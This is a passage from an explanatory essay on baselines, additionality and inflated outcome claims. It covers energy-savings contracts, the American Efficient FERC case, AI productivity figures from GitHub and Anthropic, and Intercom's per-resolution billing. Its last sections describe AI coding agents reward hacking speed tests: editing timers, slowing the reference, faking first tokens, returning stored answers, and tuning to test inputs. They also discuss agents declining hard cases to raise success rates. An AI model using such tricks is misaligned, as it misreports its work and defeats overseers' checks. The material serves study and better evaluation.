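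The agencies' own conduct caused the missing savings that GAO counted in the 14 projects. In 13 of them, the agency had not operated or maintained the equipment as agreed, and in six it had removed or abandoned some of it. The Army closed part of a base where the contractor had installed equipment in many buildings, and the contractor reported what that equipment would have saved had it kept running. After a new steam system was damaged at a Justice Department site, the contractor blamed improper operation by the department's staff and did not change the savings it reported.

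These changes were often reasonable, since a base has to close buildings it no longer needs. Paying the contractor in full is also reasonable, because it supplied working equipment and had no say in the closure. The mistake is to use the same number to settle the payment and to report the savings, because the Army owed the contractor money for savings that did not exist.

Energy prices are also commonly stipulated, since nobody can know the price of gas in year 15 of a contract. GAO found three projects in which the stipulated prices had made reported savings too high.

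| Project | What the plan assumed | What happened | Savings reported but not achieved that year | Share of reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force sewer upgrade | The equipment would stay in use | The Air Force removed it | Over $104,000 | About 40% |
| Department of Energy project | A price for natural gas | Gas was much cheaper | About $147,000 | About 44% |
| Justice Department project | A price for natural gas | Gas was much cheaper | About $477,000 | About 30% |
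| Air Force switch from oil to gas heating | No seasonal rise in gas prices | Gas cost more in winter | About $160,000 | About 5% |

Where the gas was cheaper, the projects may have saved as much gas as the contractors reported, but the gas was worth less. Stipulated prices can also be too low. When Oak Ridge recalculated the savings of 22 projects at actual prices in 2007, 16 saved more money than their contractors reported and six saved less. Cheap shale gas arrived afterwards, and the Department of Energy had not repeated the recalculation by the time of GAO's review.

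GAO picked the 20 projects from about 530 to cover all seven agencies in its review and a range of dates and contract sizes. It did not pick them at random, so 14 out of 20 does not mean that about 70% of all federal projects overstated their savings. The share among the other 510 could be much higher or lower. GAO also did not work out whether each project's total was too high. Some equipment outperformed its plan and may have made up for losses elsewhere. The losses that agencies could estimate ranged from negligible to nearly half of a project's reported savings. Those from changes to thermostats and operating hours, the most common problem, were usually negligible.

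The review shows that a large gap can exist without anyone noticing. Contractors did not have to calculate savings lost through the customer's actions, and most reports gave too little information for GAO to calculate them. Agency staff also often failed to watch the measurements or sign off on the reports.

GAO recommended that contractors report the lost savings separately, without changing who pays for them. According to GAO, the Department of Energy added this requirement to its guidelines in November 2015. A year later, it asked contractors with older contracts for the same information and let them use a simpler method to avoid raising measurement costs. An overseer with both numbers can pay the contractor what it is owed and still see that the sewer equipment is gone.

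### When the parties call something else a saving

At Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, the parties stipulated the value of something that turned out not to be a saving. In 2008 the Army ordered a set of energy projects from Honeywell, including rooftop solar panels, and the next year it added a second solar array. New Jersey issues a certificate for each megawatt-hour of solar electricity, and the owner of a solar array can sell the certificates separately from the electricity. The state's utilities must get a share of their power from renewable sources, and they can meet this requirement by buying certificates.

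The contract initially valued the base's electricity at 14.06 cents per kWh. For the second array, it valued the certificates at 40.5 cents per kWh for the first five years. Each kWh from those panels therefore counted as about 55 cents of savings, nearly three-quarters of it from the certificate. Honeywell was to sell the certificates for the government, and the government's payments to Honeywell were based on the combined figure.

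The Air Force took over the contract and in 2011 tried to cancel the solar part. Honeywell appealed, arguing that its contract told it to pursue financial incentives such as the certificates, and that income from selling them spared the government from spending its own energy budget. In accounting terms this is a good argument, since a dollar of income pays as much of the electricity bill as a dollar saved.

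The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals rejected it. In *Appeal of Honeywell International, Inc* (2013), administrative judge Melnick explained that federal law defines energy savings mainly as a reduction in the cost of energy from a base cost. The solar electricity reduced how much the Army base had to buy, but selling a certificate did not reduce it any further. In 2007, Congress had added only sales of surplus electricity to the definition, and a certificate is not electricity. The Board also found that the Army's contracting officers had no power to let Honeywell sell government property. Both officers had consulted lawyers and believed they could approve the arrangement, but their agreement did not make it lawful.

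In 2017 the Board decided what Honeywell should get for the panels. Honeywell wanted $23.2 million and the government offered $700,962. The Board started from the contract prices, subtracted about $2.55 million per array for the certificates, then took off 7% for the savings guarantee that Honeywell no longer had to honour. This left $3.66 million for the roof array and $2.56 million for the other, which had saved the government nothing because the government had never connected it. The Board then added interest and deducted what the government had already paid.

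The parties had also stipulated that electricity prices would rise by 2.8% a year, but a government engineer wanted to use 1.01%. After 20 years, the price would be 24.4 cents per kWh at the higher rate and 17.2 cents at the lower, a difference of more than 40%. Melnick kept the 2.8% because the contract gave its source, while the government had not produced the tables behind its own number. Once the parties have written down an assumption and its source, the side that wants to change it needs better evidence.

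### GitHub's year or two

AI companies also publish figures that combine measurements with assumptions. A company that announces how much work its AI did usually chooses the assumptions on its own, whereas a stipulated value in an energy contract is at least in writing, and the customer has agreed to it.

In 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in the Rust programming language. Stephen Toub led the work and had coding agents write most of the new code. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) estimated that before agents the rewrite "would have taken a whole team of developers a year or two". Downie (2026) quotes this sentence in *Making the migration affordable*.

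GitHub measured more than 800,000 lines of Rust, about 14.5 weeks of work and roughly $120,000 spent on running the AI models, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the code arrived in 128 batches with automated tests and human review. Nobody measured the assumed duration of a year or two, or the assumed team size.

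Those two assumptions allow a wide range of estimates. Five developers working for one year make five person-years, and ten working for two years make 20. One engineer working for 14.5 weeks makes about 0.28. The assumed team would therefore need between 18 and 72 times as much labour as the project took. Jovanović points out that teammates also reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. If together they spent as much time as Toub did, the range drops to between 9 and 36 times.

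To test the estimate, GitHub could draw ten of the 128 batches at random, give the old code to engineers who have not seen the new version, and have them log their hours as they port it by hand. If the ten batches took 400 hours, the whole job would take about 5,100, or just under three person-years. This would be a rough answer because some batches are far larger than others, but it would be based on hours actually worked. Records of earlier manual ports would take less work to use but would be less convincing. For example, Downie's own blogging software, which he began moving to a new framework in 2017, had roughly 40,000 lines of C#, so its hours would need to be scaled up about twentyfold.

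A harder problem is that Toub's post describes a rewrite of this size as too much work to justify before agents. Without them, GitHub would presumably have kept the old program. In that case, the person-years measure the work in a project that GitHub would not have undertaken. GitHub did gain a better program, and it has a real baseline for that improvement because it can still run the old version against the new one. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version was 3 to 6 times faster when it ran as a separate process.

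### Anthropic's code per engineer

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports two figures from the amended filing. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code.

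This baseline is better than GitHub's because 2024 is an actual year for which Anthropic has records. But taking 45 times the code to mean 45 times the work assumes that the average line in 2026 accomplishes as much as the average line in 2024, much as the lighting contractor's figure assumes that the lamps burn for 3,000 hours. The average line could easily accomplish less now, since an engineer who no longer has to type the code may accept a long solution where a short one would do, or build tools that were never worth building by hand. If the average line accomplishes a tenth as much as it did in 2024, the gain in work is 4.5 times.

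Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. An earlier count of code had suggested an eightfold gain, which Anthropic called almost certainly an overstatement, according to the news site Tokenfeed. A survey of 130 employees suggested a fourfold gain, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

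Research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish, so it can speed up much less than coding does. The under-twofold figure is therefore compatible with the 45, but it is a reason not to use the 45 as a measure of progress.

Anthropic could compare the value of a line of code in the two years by drawing random code changes from each, removing the dates and names, and asking experienced engineers how much each change accomplished. It could also check how much of the code is still in use a year later. Neither test would establish what the engineers would have produced in 2026 without Claude. The company has hired people and changed its products since 2024, and only a comparison with similar work done without Claude would separate the effects of those changes from Claude's. Such a comparison would run into the same difficulty METR had in persuading developers to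 work without AI.

### Who led the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

The data record real work by people and Claude. The assumptions are that the models can identify who led a piece of work, and that the pieces they rated add up to a meaningful share of the whole. If Claude leads many small tasks and people lead a few large ones, the share depends heavily on whether Anthropic counts tasks, hours or computing power.

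Small rating errors can matter too. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work and the rating model is right 90% of the time. The model correctly attributes 18% of the work to Claude, but also wrongly attributes to it 8% that people led, so Claude's measured share is 26%.

The February estimate is evidence against an error that large. If the model wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of people's work, its February estimate would have been about 10%, but it was below 1%. This is reassuring only if the same model rated both months and the cases were equally easy to rate, and the August cases were probably harder. When Claude does little, it is obvious who led. By August, a researcher might have suggested an idea, let Claude design and run the experiment, and then rejected half of its conclusions. Two careful people could disagree about who led that work.

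Human researchers could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's answers, with at least two people rating each record to measure how often people agree. A model from another company could also rate them, in case Claude's ratings are biased in its own favour. Anthropic has already run one test that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

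Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure time saved. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people did the rest at their old speed, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Time spent supervising Claude would lower that multiple, and Claude's help with the work people still led would raise it.

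## Credit for what would have happened anyway

An agent can measure a result accurately, compare it with a fair baseline and still deserve no credit for it. Suppose a contractor pays a $50 rebate to a shopper who buys a refrigerator that uses 100 kWh a year less than a standard new model. The saving is real, but the contractor caused none of it if the shopper had already chosen that refrigerator before hearing of the rebate.

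Additionality is the requirement that a credited result would not have happened anyway. Failing this test is different from inflating a baseline, which makes an improvement look larger than it is. The rebated refrigerator really does save 100 kWh compared with a standard model, but an overseer who pays for the rebate needs to compare it with what the shopper would have bought without the rebate.

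### Free riders and the net-to-gross ratio

In energy programmes, free riders are people who accept a payment for something they would have done anyway. Evaluators account for them with a net-to-gross ratio, which is the savings the programme caused divided by the total savings of everyone who took part.

Say 1,000 shoppers claim the $50 rebate, and 700 of them would have bought the same refrigerator without it. If each refrigerator saves 100 kWh a year, the gross saving is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 kWh a year. The net saving is 300 × 100 = 30,000 kWh a year, so the ratio of net to gross is 0.3. The rebates cost $50,000, which is 50 cents for each kWh of gross annual saving but $1.67 for each kWh of annual saving that the programme caused.

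A programme can also have effects on people who never claim the money. If another 50 shoppers notice the display and buy the efficient model without asking for a rebate, evaluators count this as spillover, and the ratio rises:

net-to-gross ratio = 1 − free-rider share + spillover share = 1 − 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.35

Nobody can identify the 700 free riders from the 1,000 receipts, because their receipts look like everyone else's. An evaluator could estimate their number from sales in similar towns without the rebate, where shops might sell 700 of the refrigerators for every 1,000 sold in towns that have it. Asking the shoppers is cheaper, but they would have to guess what they would have done without the rebate, and the developers in METR's study guessed badly at a similar question.

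### American Efficient's fifteen cents

On 15 April 2026, FERC ordered the North Carolina company American Efficient and five affiliates to pay more than $1.1 billion over electricity savings that FERC says the companies did not cause. American Efficient sold the savings in capacity auctions, where grid operators pay for promises to have enough power available in a future year. Power plants promise to generate electricity, and from 2009 the grid operator PJM also let energy-efficiency projects promise lower demand at the same price per megawatt.

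American Efficient joined PJM's auctions in 2014 and those of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and Gulf South, in 2017. It bought data on sales of light bulbs and appliances from shops, distributors and manufacturers, calculated how much electricity the products would save, and sold the total at auction. It installed nothing and had no contracts with the people who used the products.

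One product was a refrigerator that Home Depot sold for $10,619. For each sale, American Efficient paid Home Depot 15 cents and in return claimed the right to the refrigerator's energy savings. Home Depot did not have to promote the model or lower its price, and nobody told the buyer about the arrangement. Passing on the whole payment would have saved the buyer only 15 cents. American Efficient made the same kind of claim for more than a billion items.

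Some of the sales took place before American Efficient had any agreement with the seller. The company called these "historicals", and in some years they made up about a third of the megawatts it sold in one market. A 15-cent payment can't cause a sale that has already happened. Asked to explain how payments could have produced the historicals, the company's head of origination said, "I don't wish to make the case."

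Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) itemizes the receipts. PJM paid about $465.8 million for capacity and $26.9 million for "overperformance" during a 2022 winter storm, and MISO paid about $15.5 million, for a total of roughly $508 million. FERC ordered the companies to return about $410 million in profits, plus interest, and to pay a $722 million penalty.

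FERC found three violations. American Efficient did not own or control the savings it sold. Its programme was not "designed to achieve" a reduction in electricity use, as the market rules require. FERC interprets that phrase as requiring additionality. The company also misled the grid operators, for example by not telling PJM how small its payments were.

### Why sales records could not expose the problem

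An auditor would have found that shops had sold the products and, after visiting a thousand kitchens, that the efficient refrigerators were there. A meter on each refrigerator could have confirmed the saving. But none of this evidence would show what people would have bought if American Efficient had not been paying the shops.

The dates were the exception, because an auditor could have compared the date of each sale with the date of the agreement to find the historicals. This comparison would not have identified the free riders among later sales.

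Asking what the payments were supposed to do was more useful. American Efficient did not tie any payment to the product's price, regularly check whether sales rose or require shops to spend the money on promotion. FERC reasoned that a company trying to increase sales would have done all three.

Two other grid operators had removed the company years earlier after looking at its agreements and payments. ISO New England wrote in August 2019 that it had let American Efficient take part only because it had relied on statements that turned out to be false. It found no discernible benefit from the programme and said that paying a retailer a nominal fee did not entitle the company to capacity payments. MISO disqualified the company in 2021 because it had not adequately documented that it owned the savings or had equivalent contractual rights. American Efficient challenged neither decision and did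 not tell PJM about them. According to its policy director at the time, leadership worried that doing so would "poke the bear" in its most important market.

### The company's defence

American Efficient denies wrongdoing. According to Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*, the company says that its agreements gave it the right to the savings and that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times. *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the company's lawyers as saying that the grid operators "received what they paid for". The company also argues that its payments made efficient products more profitable for shops, which gave them a reason to sell more.

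Statements by the company's own staff undercut that last argument. In 2018 the head of origination told a potential partner that "we do not need to provide additionality". The policy director, who later resigned, testified that the company did not believe it was causing energy efficiency and was only calculating what was already occurring. INDY Week (2026) reports that the company calls her a disgruntled employee. But her account is consistent with a 2021 statement to MISO in which American Efficient contrasted its own work with utility rebates "designed to encourage" sales.

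The company has a better argument about the rules. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2024) records PJM's statement that its rules did not require sellers to show that capacity payments caused investment in efficiency. American Efficient could reasonably have read them the same way. FERC's reading depends on the word "designed", which it takes to mean that a programme must aim to reduce consumption, even if PJM never asks for proof that it did. If a court sided with the company on this point, the findings about ownership and misleading statements would still stand, because FERC treats each violation as sufficient by itself.

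No court has yet decided whether American Efficient committed fraud. The company chose a procedure under which FERC must sue to collect an unpaid penalty, and a federal court then considers the facts and the law from scratch. The 60 days for payment ran out in June 2026 with no announced payment. On 18 July the company filed for bankruptcy, reporting about $1.4 billion in liabilities and between $1 million and $10 million in assets. Carolina Journal found no FERC lawsuit to enforce the penalty as of 22 July. At the start of December, FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* still listed both the penalty and the repayment as pending.

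The company filed its own suit against FERC in January 2025, arguing among other things that the fraud allegations belong before a jury. In November 2025, a federal judge refused to halt FERC's proceeding, and the suit was still open in July 2026.

### PJM ends its efficiency payments

In September 2024, while FERC's staff were still investigating, PJM asked FERC for permission to stop paying any efficiency project through its capacity market, starting with the 2026/2027 delivery year. FERC approved the request that November. PJM had argued that people buy efficient products because of their electricity bills, stricter standards and utility programmes, so its payments went to reductions that "would naturally occur".

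PJM's original reason for the payments applied no matter who caused the savings. In 2009, its demand forecast took about four years to reflect new efficient appliances, so it was buying more capacity than it needed. Counting efficient refrigerators helped correct the forecast, even if every buyer would have bought one anyway. The lawyers' claim that grid operators received what they paid for has some merit for those early years, although a grid operator could presumably buy refrigerator sales data for much less than $500 million.

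In 2016 PJM introduced a forecast that included expected efficiency gains, which removed that justification for the payments. The appeals court opinion attached to Affirmed Energy's *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose efficient products reduce demand from 120 megawatts to 100, and the new forecast correctly predicts 100. If PJM buys 20 of those 100 megawatts from efficiency sellers, it counts the same saving twice and has only 80 megawatts of actual capacity.

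PJM therefore added a megawatt to its target for every megawatt of efficiency it bought. In the example, it would aim for 120 megawatts and get 100 from other suppliers, as it would have without the efficiency sellers. Electricity customers would pay for the other 20 and get nothing for them. For 2025/2026 alone, efficiency payments came to $144 million.

Closing the programme also ended payments to any project that had caused savings. FERC acknowledged that its decision might weaken the incentive to invest in efficiency but thought lower costs for customers mattered more. Several utilities told PJM that they would continue their own efficiency programmes.

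Affirmed Energy, an American Efficient subsidiary, sued because PJM's rules had let a successful project return for up to three more years. The appeals court ruled against it in February 2026, with one judge dissenting in part. In July the company asked the Supreme Court for more time to file an appeal.

### Paying an AI agent per resolution

Some companies now sell AI agents by the result, which raises the same question of what would have happened without them. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, charges businesses for each "outcome" its AI agent Fin delivers. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, gives the billing rules:

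| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer replies that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated by the answer and just leaves | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge |
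| The customer asks for a person and Fin hands over the conversation | Normally none |
| Fin follows a procedure that the business set up to end with a person | $0.99 |
| Fin judges that a sales prospect meets the business's criteria and routes them to a call, trial or sign-up | $9.99 |

Intercom counts a customer's silence after an answer from Fin as success, which it calls an "assumed resolution". A customer who asks for a person can still count as resolved if the business has set Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying. Intercom's marketing page *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* describes Fin as counting only issues "confirmed solved", but the billing rules are broader.

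A silent customer may have got the answer they needed, or they may have given up, in which case Fin achieved nothing. The problem may also have gone away for reasons unrelated to Fin, for instance because a late parcel arrived while the customer was typing. Only this last case raises a question of additionality, because the problem was resolved without Fin's help.

Suppose Fin bills a shop $594 for 600 resolutions in a month. If 100 of those customers gave up and 200 would have found the answer on the order-tracking page, Fin helped 300 people who would otherwise have gone without an answer. Excluding the customers who gave up, the net-to-gross ratio is 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6. The shop paid $1.98 for each additional resolution, instead of $0.99.

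Sher's example of a billable resolution is a shopper who asks for running shoes under $100 and browses Fin's suggestions. Many shoppers could have got the same list from the shop's price filter. More money is at stake with the $9.99 charge. Someone who asks Fin a question before starting a free trial may have come to the website intending to start one, much as the person in the refrigerator example had already decided on the $10,619 model.

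The rules give the business some protection. Intercom lets the business see every conversation it paid for, doesn't charge extra if the shopper buys the shoes, and removes a charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation. But the rules make no deduction for cases that would have closed without the agent's help, and no one can identify those cases from a transcript.

The business's old records can give a rough estimate of how many questions would close without the agent. If 12% of customers used to withdraw their questions before anyone replied, at least that share of similar questions would probably close without any help. Withholding the agent from a randomly chosen group of customers would give a better estimate.

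Whether an outcome would have happened anyway also depends on which outcome the business is buying. If an employee would have answered the question, the customer would have got help without Fin, but the business would have paid for the employee's time. A business that wants to cut staff costs should credit Fin with those cases. It should not count customers who would never have contacted staff, including those who asked only because a chat window was open.

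Charging for a conversation when the customer stops replying could also affect how an agent behaves. If a customer asks an unclear question and is about to leave, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guesses at an answer but nothing if it asks a clarifying question. Nothing in the rules suggests that Intercom trains Fin to guess, but a vendor that trained an agent to maximise billable outcomes would reward it for guessing.

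### How choosing cases raises the success rate

An agent with some control over which cases it takes can improve its record without getting better at the work. Suppose a company receives 500 routine questions and 500 difficult ones. The agent can solve 95% of the routine questions and 40% of the difficult ones. Without help, 80% of customers with routine questions would find the answer themselves, but only 5% of customers with difficult questions would.

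| Cases the agent takes | Solved | Success rate | Would have closed unaided | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 675 | 67.5% | 425 | 250 |
| Only the 500 routine ones | 475 | 95% | 400 | 75 |

The agent raises its success rate from 67.5% to 95% by declining the difficult questions, but its contribution falls by 70%. It succeeds most often on the questions customers need the least help with. Its success rate could also rise if the company's managers sent it only routine questions, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent or anyone else set out to cheat.

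Payment per resolution is less vulnerable to this than a target for the success rate, because a declined case earns nothing. But the vendor still has an incentive to decline difficult cases if they cost more to attempt. At $0.99 per resolution, a difficult case brings in an average of 40 cents. If the vendor spends 60 cents on computing for each attempt, it loses an average of 20 cents per difficult case and has a reason to make the agent hand them over.

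Handing difficult cases to staff may be the right decision if people handle them better, but it is a mistake to compare the agent's 95% success rate with the staff's rate on those harder cases. Intercom defines Fin's resolution rate as the percentage of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, so handing over a conversation lowers the rate. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't correct for a business sending Fin only simple questions. An overseer can decide which cases the agent gets, or at least report results for routine and difficult cases separately and include those the agent declined.

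### When people and agents share a task

When Intercom charges $0.99 for some of Fin's handovers, customers pay for part of a job. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* argues that handling a complex interaction and passing it on with context can also be a valuable outcome. That is fair if the agent's questions save the employee time. But if the agent's report and the employee's report each count the case as a resolution, the same case is counted twice.

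Knowing what would have happened without an agent does not settle who deserves the credit. For example, an agent might collect the details of refund requests and a person might approve them, under company rules that don't let either do the other's part. Together they complete 60 refunds a day. If either were missing, there would be none, so each can truthfully claim to have caused all 60, even though their claims add up to 120.

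With ordinary questions, the person and the agent could each do some of the work alone. Say the person would answer 40 a day alone and the agent 30, but together they would answer 60 rather than 70 because the person spends time checking the agent's answers. The agent adds 20 to what the person would have done, and the person adds 30 to what the agent would have done, which accounts for only 50 of the 60. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the full 60 by averaging what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The agent gets (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25 and the person gets (40 + 30) ÷ 2 = 35.

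That split might be a fair way to divide a bonus between two people. A company that already employs the person and is deciding whether to keep the agent should use 20, because that is how many answers it would lose by cancelling. If the vendor bills for the 30 questions the agent handles each day, the company pays $29.70 for those 20 extra answers, or about $1.49 each.

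## Speedup claims by AI coding agents

Some AI coding agents have reported speedups of several hundred times for programs that skipped the work. Such false claims occur even though an overseer can measure the baseline, by running the old and new programs on the same computer and timing them. By contrast, a company that credits an agent with 20 extra answers a day has to estimate what its staff would have done alone. Researchers can repeat speed tests thousands of times, and they have studied speedups more closely than any other outcome claim that AI agents make.

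### Four ways to inflate the ratio

The claim is a ratio:

speedup = reference time ÷ new time

The reference time, or baseline, is how long the original program takes to do the same job. If the original takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and the agent's version takes 80, the speedup is 1.25 times. If something adds 50 ms to the original's time, the speedup becomes 150 ÷ 80, or about 1.9 times, although the agent's code is no faster.

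Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A speedup can be false in four main ways, some of which can also happen by accident. In the table, the agent's program always takes 80 ms in normal use.

| What goes wrong | Reference time | New time on the clock | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 ms | 80 ms | 1.25 |
| Weakened reference: the original runs slower in the test than in normal use | 150 ms | 80 ms | 1.9 |
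| Corrupted timer: the clock records only half of the new program's time | 100 ms | 40 ms | 2.5 |
| Work outside the measurement boundary: 50 ms of the work happens while the clock is off | 100 ms | 30 ms | 3.3 |
| Tuning to the test cases alone: the program is fast only on the inputs in the test | 100 ms | 5 ms | 20 |

The true speedup is 1.25 in every row. A more accurate clock would correct only the 2.5 figure, because the other three false figures come from accurate timings of the wrong thing.

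A speedup ratio has no upper limit, unlike a percentage saving, which stops at 100%. Cutting a 100 ms job to 10 ms saves 90 ms and gives a speedup of 10. Cutting it to 0.1 ms saves only another 9.9 ms but raises the speedup to 1,000. If an overseer rewards an agent in proportion to the ratio, the last 9.9 ms add 110 times as much reward as the first 90 ms. Honest work rarely achieves ratios that large, so the largest rewards would tend to go to errors and tricks.

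### Choosing the reference

A reference can be too slow without anyone tampering with it. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems, tests how well AI models write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The reference is PyTorch, a standard software library. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual test runs PyTorch without a fast mode for multiplying matrices, which anyone can switch on with one line of code and almost no loss of accuracy. A model that uses the fast mode in its own kernel therefore appears to beat PyTorch.

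A May 2026 evaluation of seven models used a reference with the fast mode switched on and added hidden tests of correctness. The average speedup of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that chain several operations together, the new reference alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it slightly further, to 0.85. Nearly all of the apparent gain on those problems came from the fast mode being off in the original reference, a setting the model had not changed.

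The 0.88 figure is weak evidence of what agents in late 2026 can do, because each model wrote five separate versions of a kernel without a chance to test and revise them. Even so, GPT-5.5 beat the corrected reference on about half of the problems.

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave 15 agent configurations two hours and one GPU each to make a language model answer requests faster. The best agent's server was 8.08 times as fast as a plain PyTorch server. But vLLM, a free program for running language models, was 4.05 times as fast as the PyTorch server with its default settings, so the agent's server was only 2.0 times as fast as vLLM. Within the same two-hour limit, an automatic search through vLLM's settings reached 11.53 times the PyTorch server's speed, so the agent's server was 0.7 times as fast as the tuned vLLM.

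All three ratios are correct. A customer who would have installed vLLM anyway should use the 2.0, because the agent should get credit only for improving on what the customer would otherwise have used. The choice of baseline matters even more when the server handles many requests at once. Under that load, the same agent's server was 34 times as fast as plain PyTorch but about 30% slower than vLLM with its default settings.

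### A 5.1-fold speedup and where it came from

An agent with access to the test can also inflate its speedup by making the reference look slower. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication run four times faster. The agent edited the program that timed the multiplication, including by adding 50 ms to the reference time, and barely changed the multiplication itself. Thaman attributes 4.7 of the reported 5.1 times speedup to these edits.

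If the two effects multiply, the real speedup was 5.1 ÷ 4.7, or about 1.09 times. An extra 50 ms has such a large effect only on a very short job. If those 50 ms accounted for the whole factor of 4.7, the reference took about 13.5 ms without them and the new version took about 12.5 ms.

However, these numbers come from a reconstructed example, not a logged run. Thaman's main text calls the examples verbatim excerpts, but the appendix that contains them calls them "synthetic reconstructions" of patterns that recurred across runs. In the benchmark's real performance tasks, the grader timed the submitted code itself and ignored any speed the agent reported, so editing a visible timing program would not have improved the grade. The example explains how this kind of tampering works, but it is not evidence of how much it typically adds to a speedup.

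Thaman tested 13 models from four companies, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks covered data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and performance optimization, and Thaman searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Performance tasks generally had the highest rates. For o3, the rate was 14.5% on performance tasks and 7.5% on data processing.

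DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 are built on the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding good results. On performance tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate was 15.8%, compared with 0.7% for V3. This fits the idea that training on scores encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new opportunities for exploits, and all 13 models had higher exploit rates on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. An overseer who tests an agent on easy tasks could therefore overestimate its honesty on hard ones.

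### Speeds that no computer could reach

One server in the *INFERENCEBENCH* tests apparently produced 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, taking 6.4 nanoseconds for each. The server was running a language model with about seven billion parameters, and no GPU can do the necessary arithmetic that fast.

The server still passed the quality check, which was meant to ensure that agents didn't gain speed by damaging the model. Each server answered 500 multiple-choice questions and had to reach at least 95% of the original model's score. The original answered 128 correctly, so the threshold was 121.6, and this server answered 122 correctly. The check reasonably tested whether the answers were still about as good, but it could not detect a false measurement of how long they took.

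An AI judge also inspected each run's files and logs. It found that the agent had subverted the timing, so the researchers excluded the server. The judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs (6.1%). People audited 50 of its decisions and found no false accusations and one missed violation. Other flagged cases included servers that sent a fake first token, which made them seem to start answering sooner because the timing for that score ended before the real work.

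A similar problem arose in a project that aimed to produce fast kernels, not to study reward hacking. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports early speedups of more than 1,000x. After the first round of the test, a kernel could pass the correctness check by returning an answer it had stored earlier. The team then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. The team did not review the kernel code, so it depended on the tests and those rules to catch false gains.

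Physical limits can expose the most extreme speedup claims. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shortest time in which an NVIDIA chip could solve each of 235 kernel problems, based on the amount of arithmetic and data involved. A kernel's score depends on how far it closes the gap between a reference time and that limit. If the reference time is 100 ms and the limit is 20 ms, the maximum speedup is 5x, so a claim of 8x must be wrong. But a false claim of 3x would look plausible, so other checks are still needed. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own optimizing agent's submissions on these problems for reward hacking.

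### When tuning to the workload is sound

One KernelBench problem calls for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the standard test contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the numbers unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times. If the other 99 problems in a set of 100 showed no change, this result would raise the ordinary average speedup to 4.73 times. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of all 100 speedups, which would rise to only 1.06 times.

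Whether the kernel's shortcut is a trick or a valid optimization depends on the job. The kernel skips the step that replaces negative numbers, so it gives wrong answers when the input contains any, which looks like tuning to the test. But if an earlier step in the customer's program guarantees that every number is zero or more, skipping the replacement is correct, and a good engineer would do it.

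*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that specializing a program for one fixed workload can be sound engineering if a company will run it only on that workload. Engineers routinely study how people use a program and then speed up the most common cases. A benchmark's designers therefore have to decide whether to measure performance on one particular workload or the ability to speed up a whole family of workloads.

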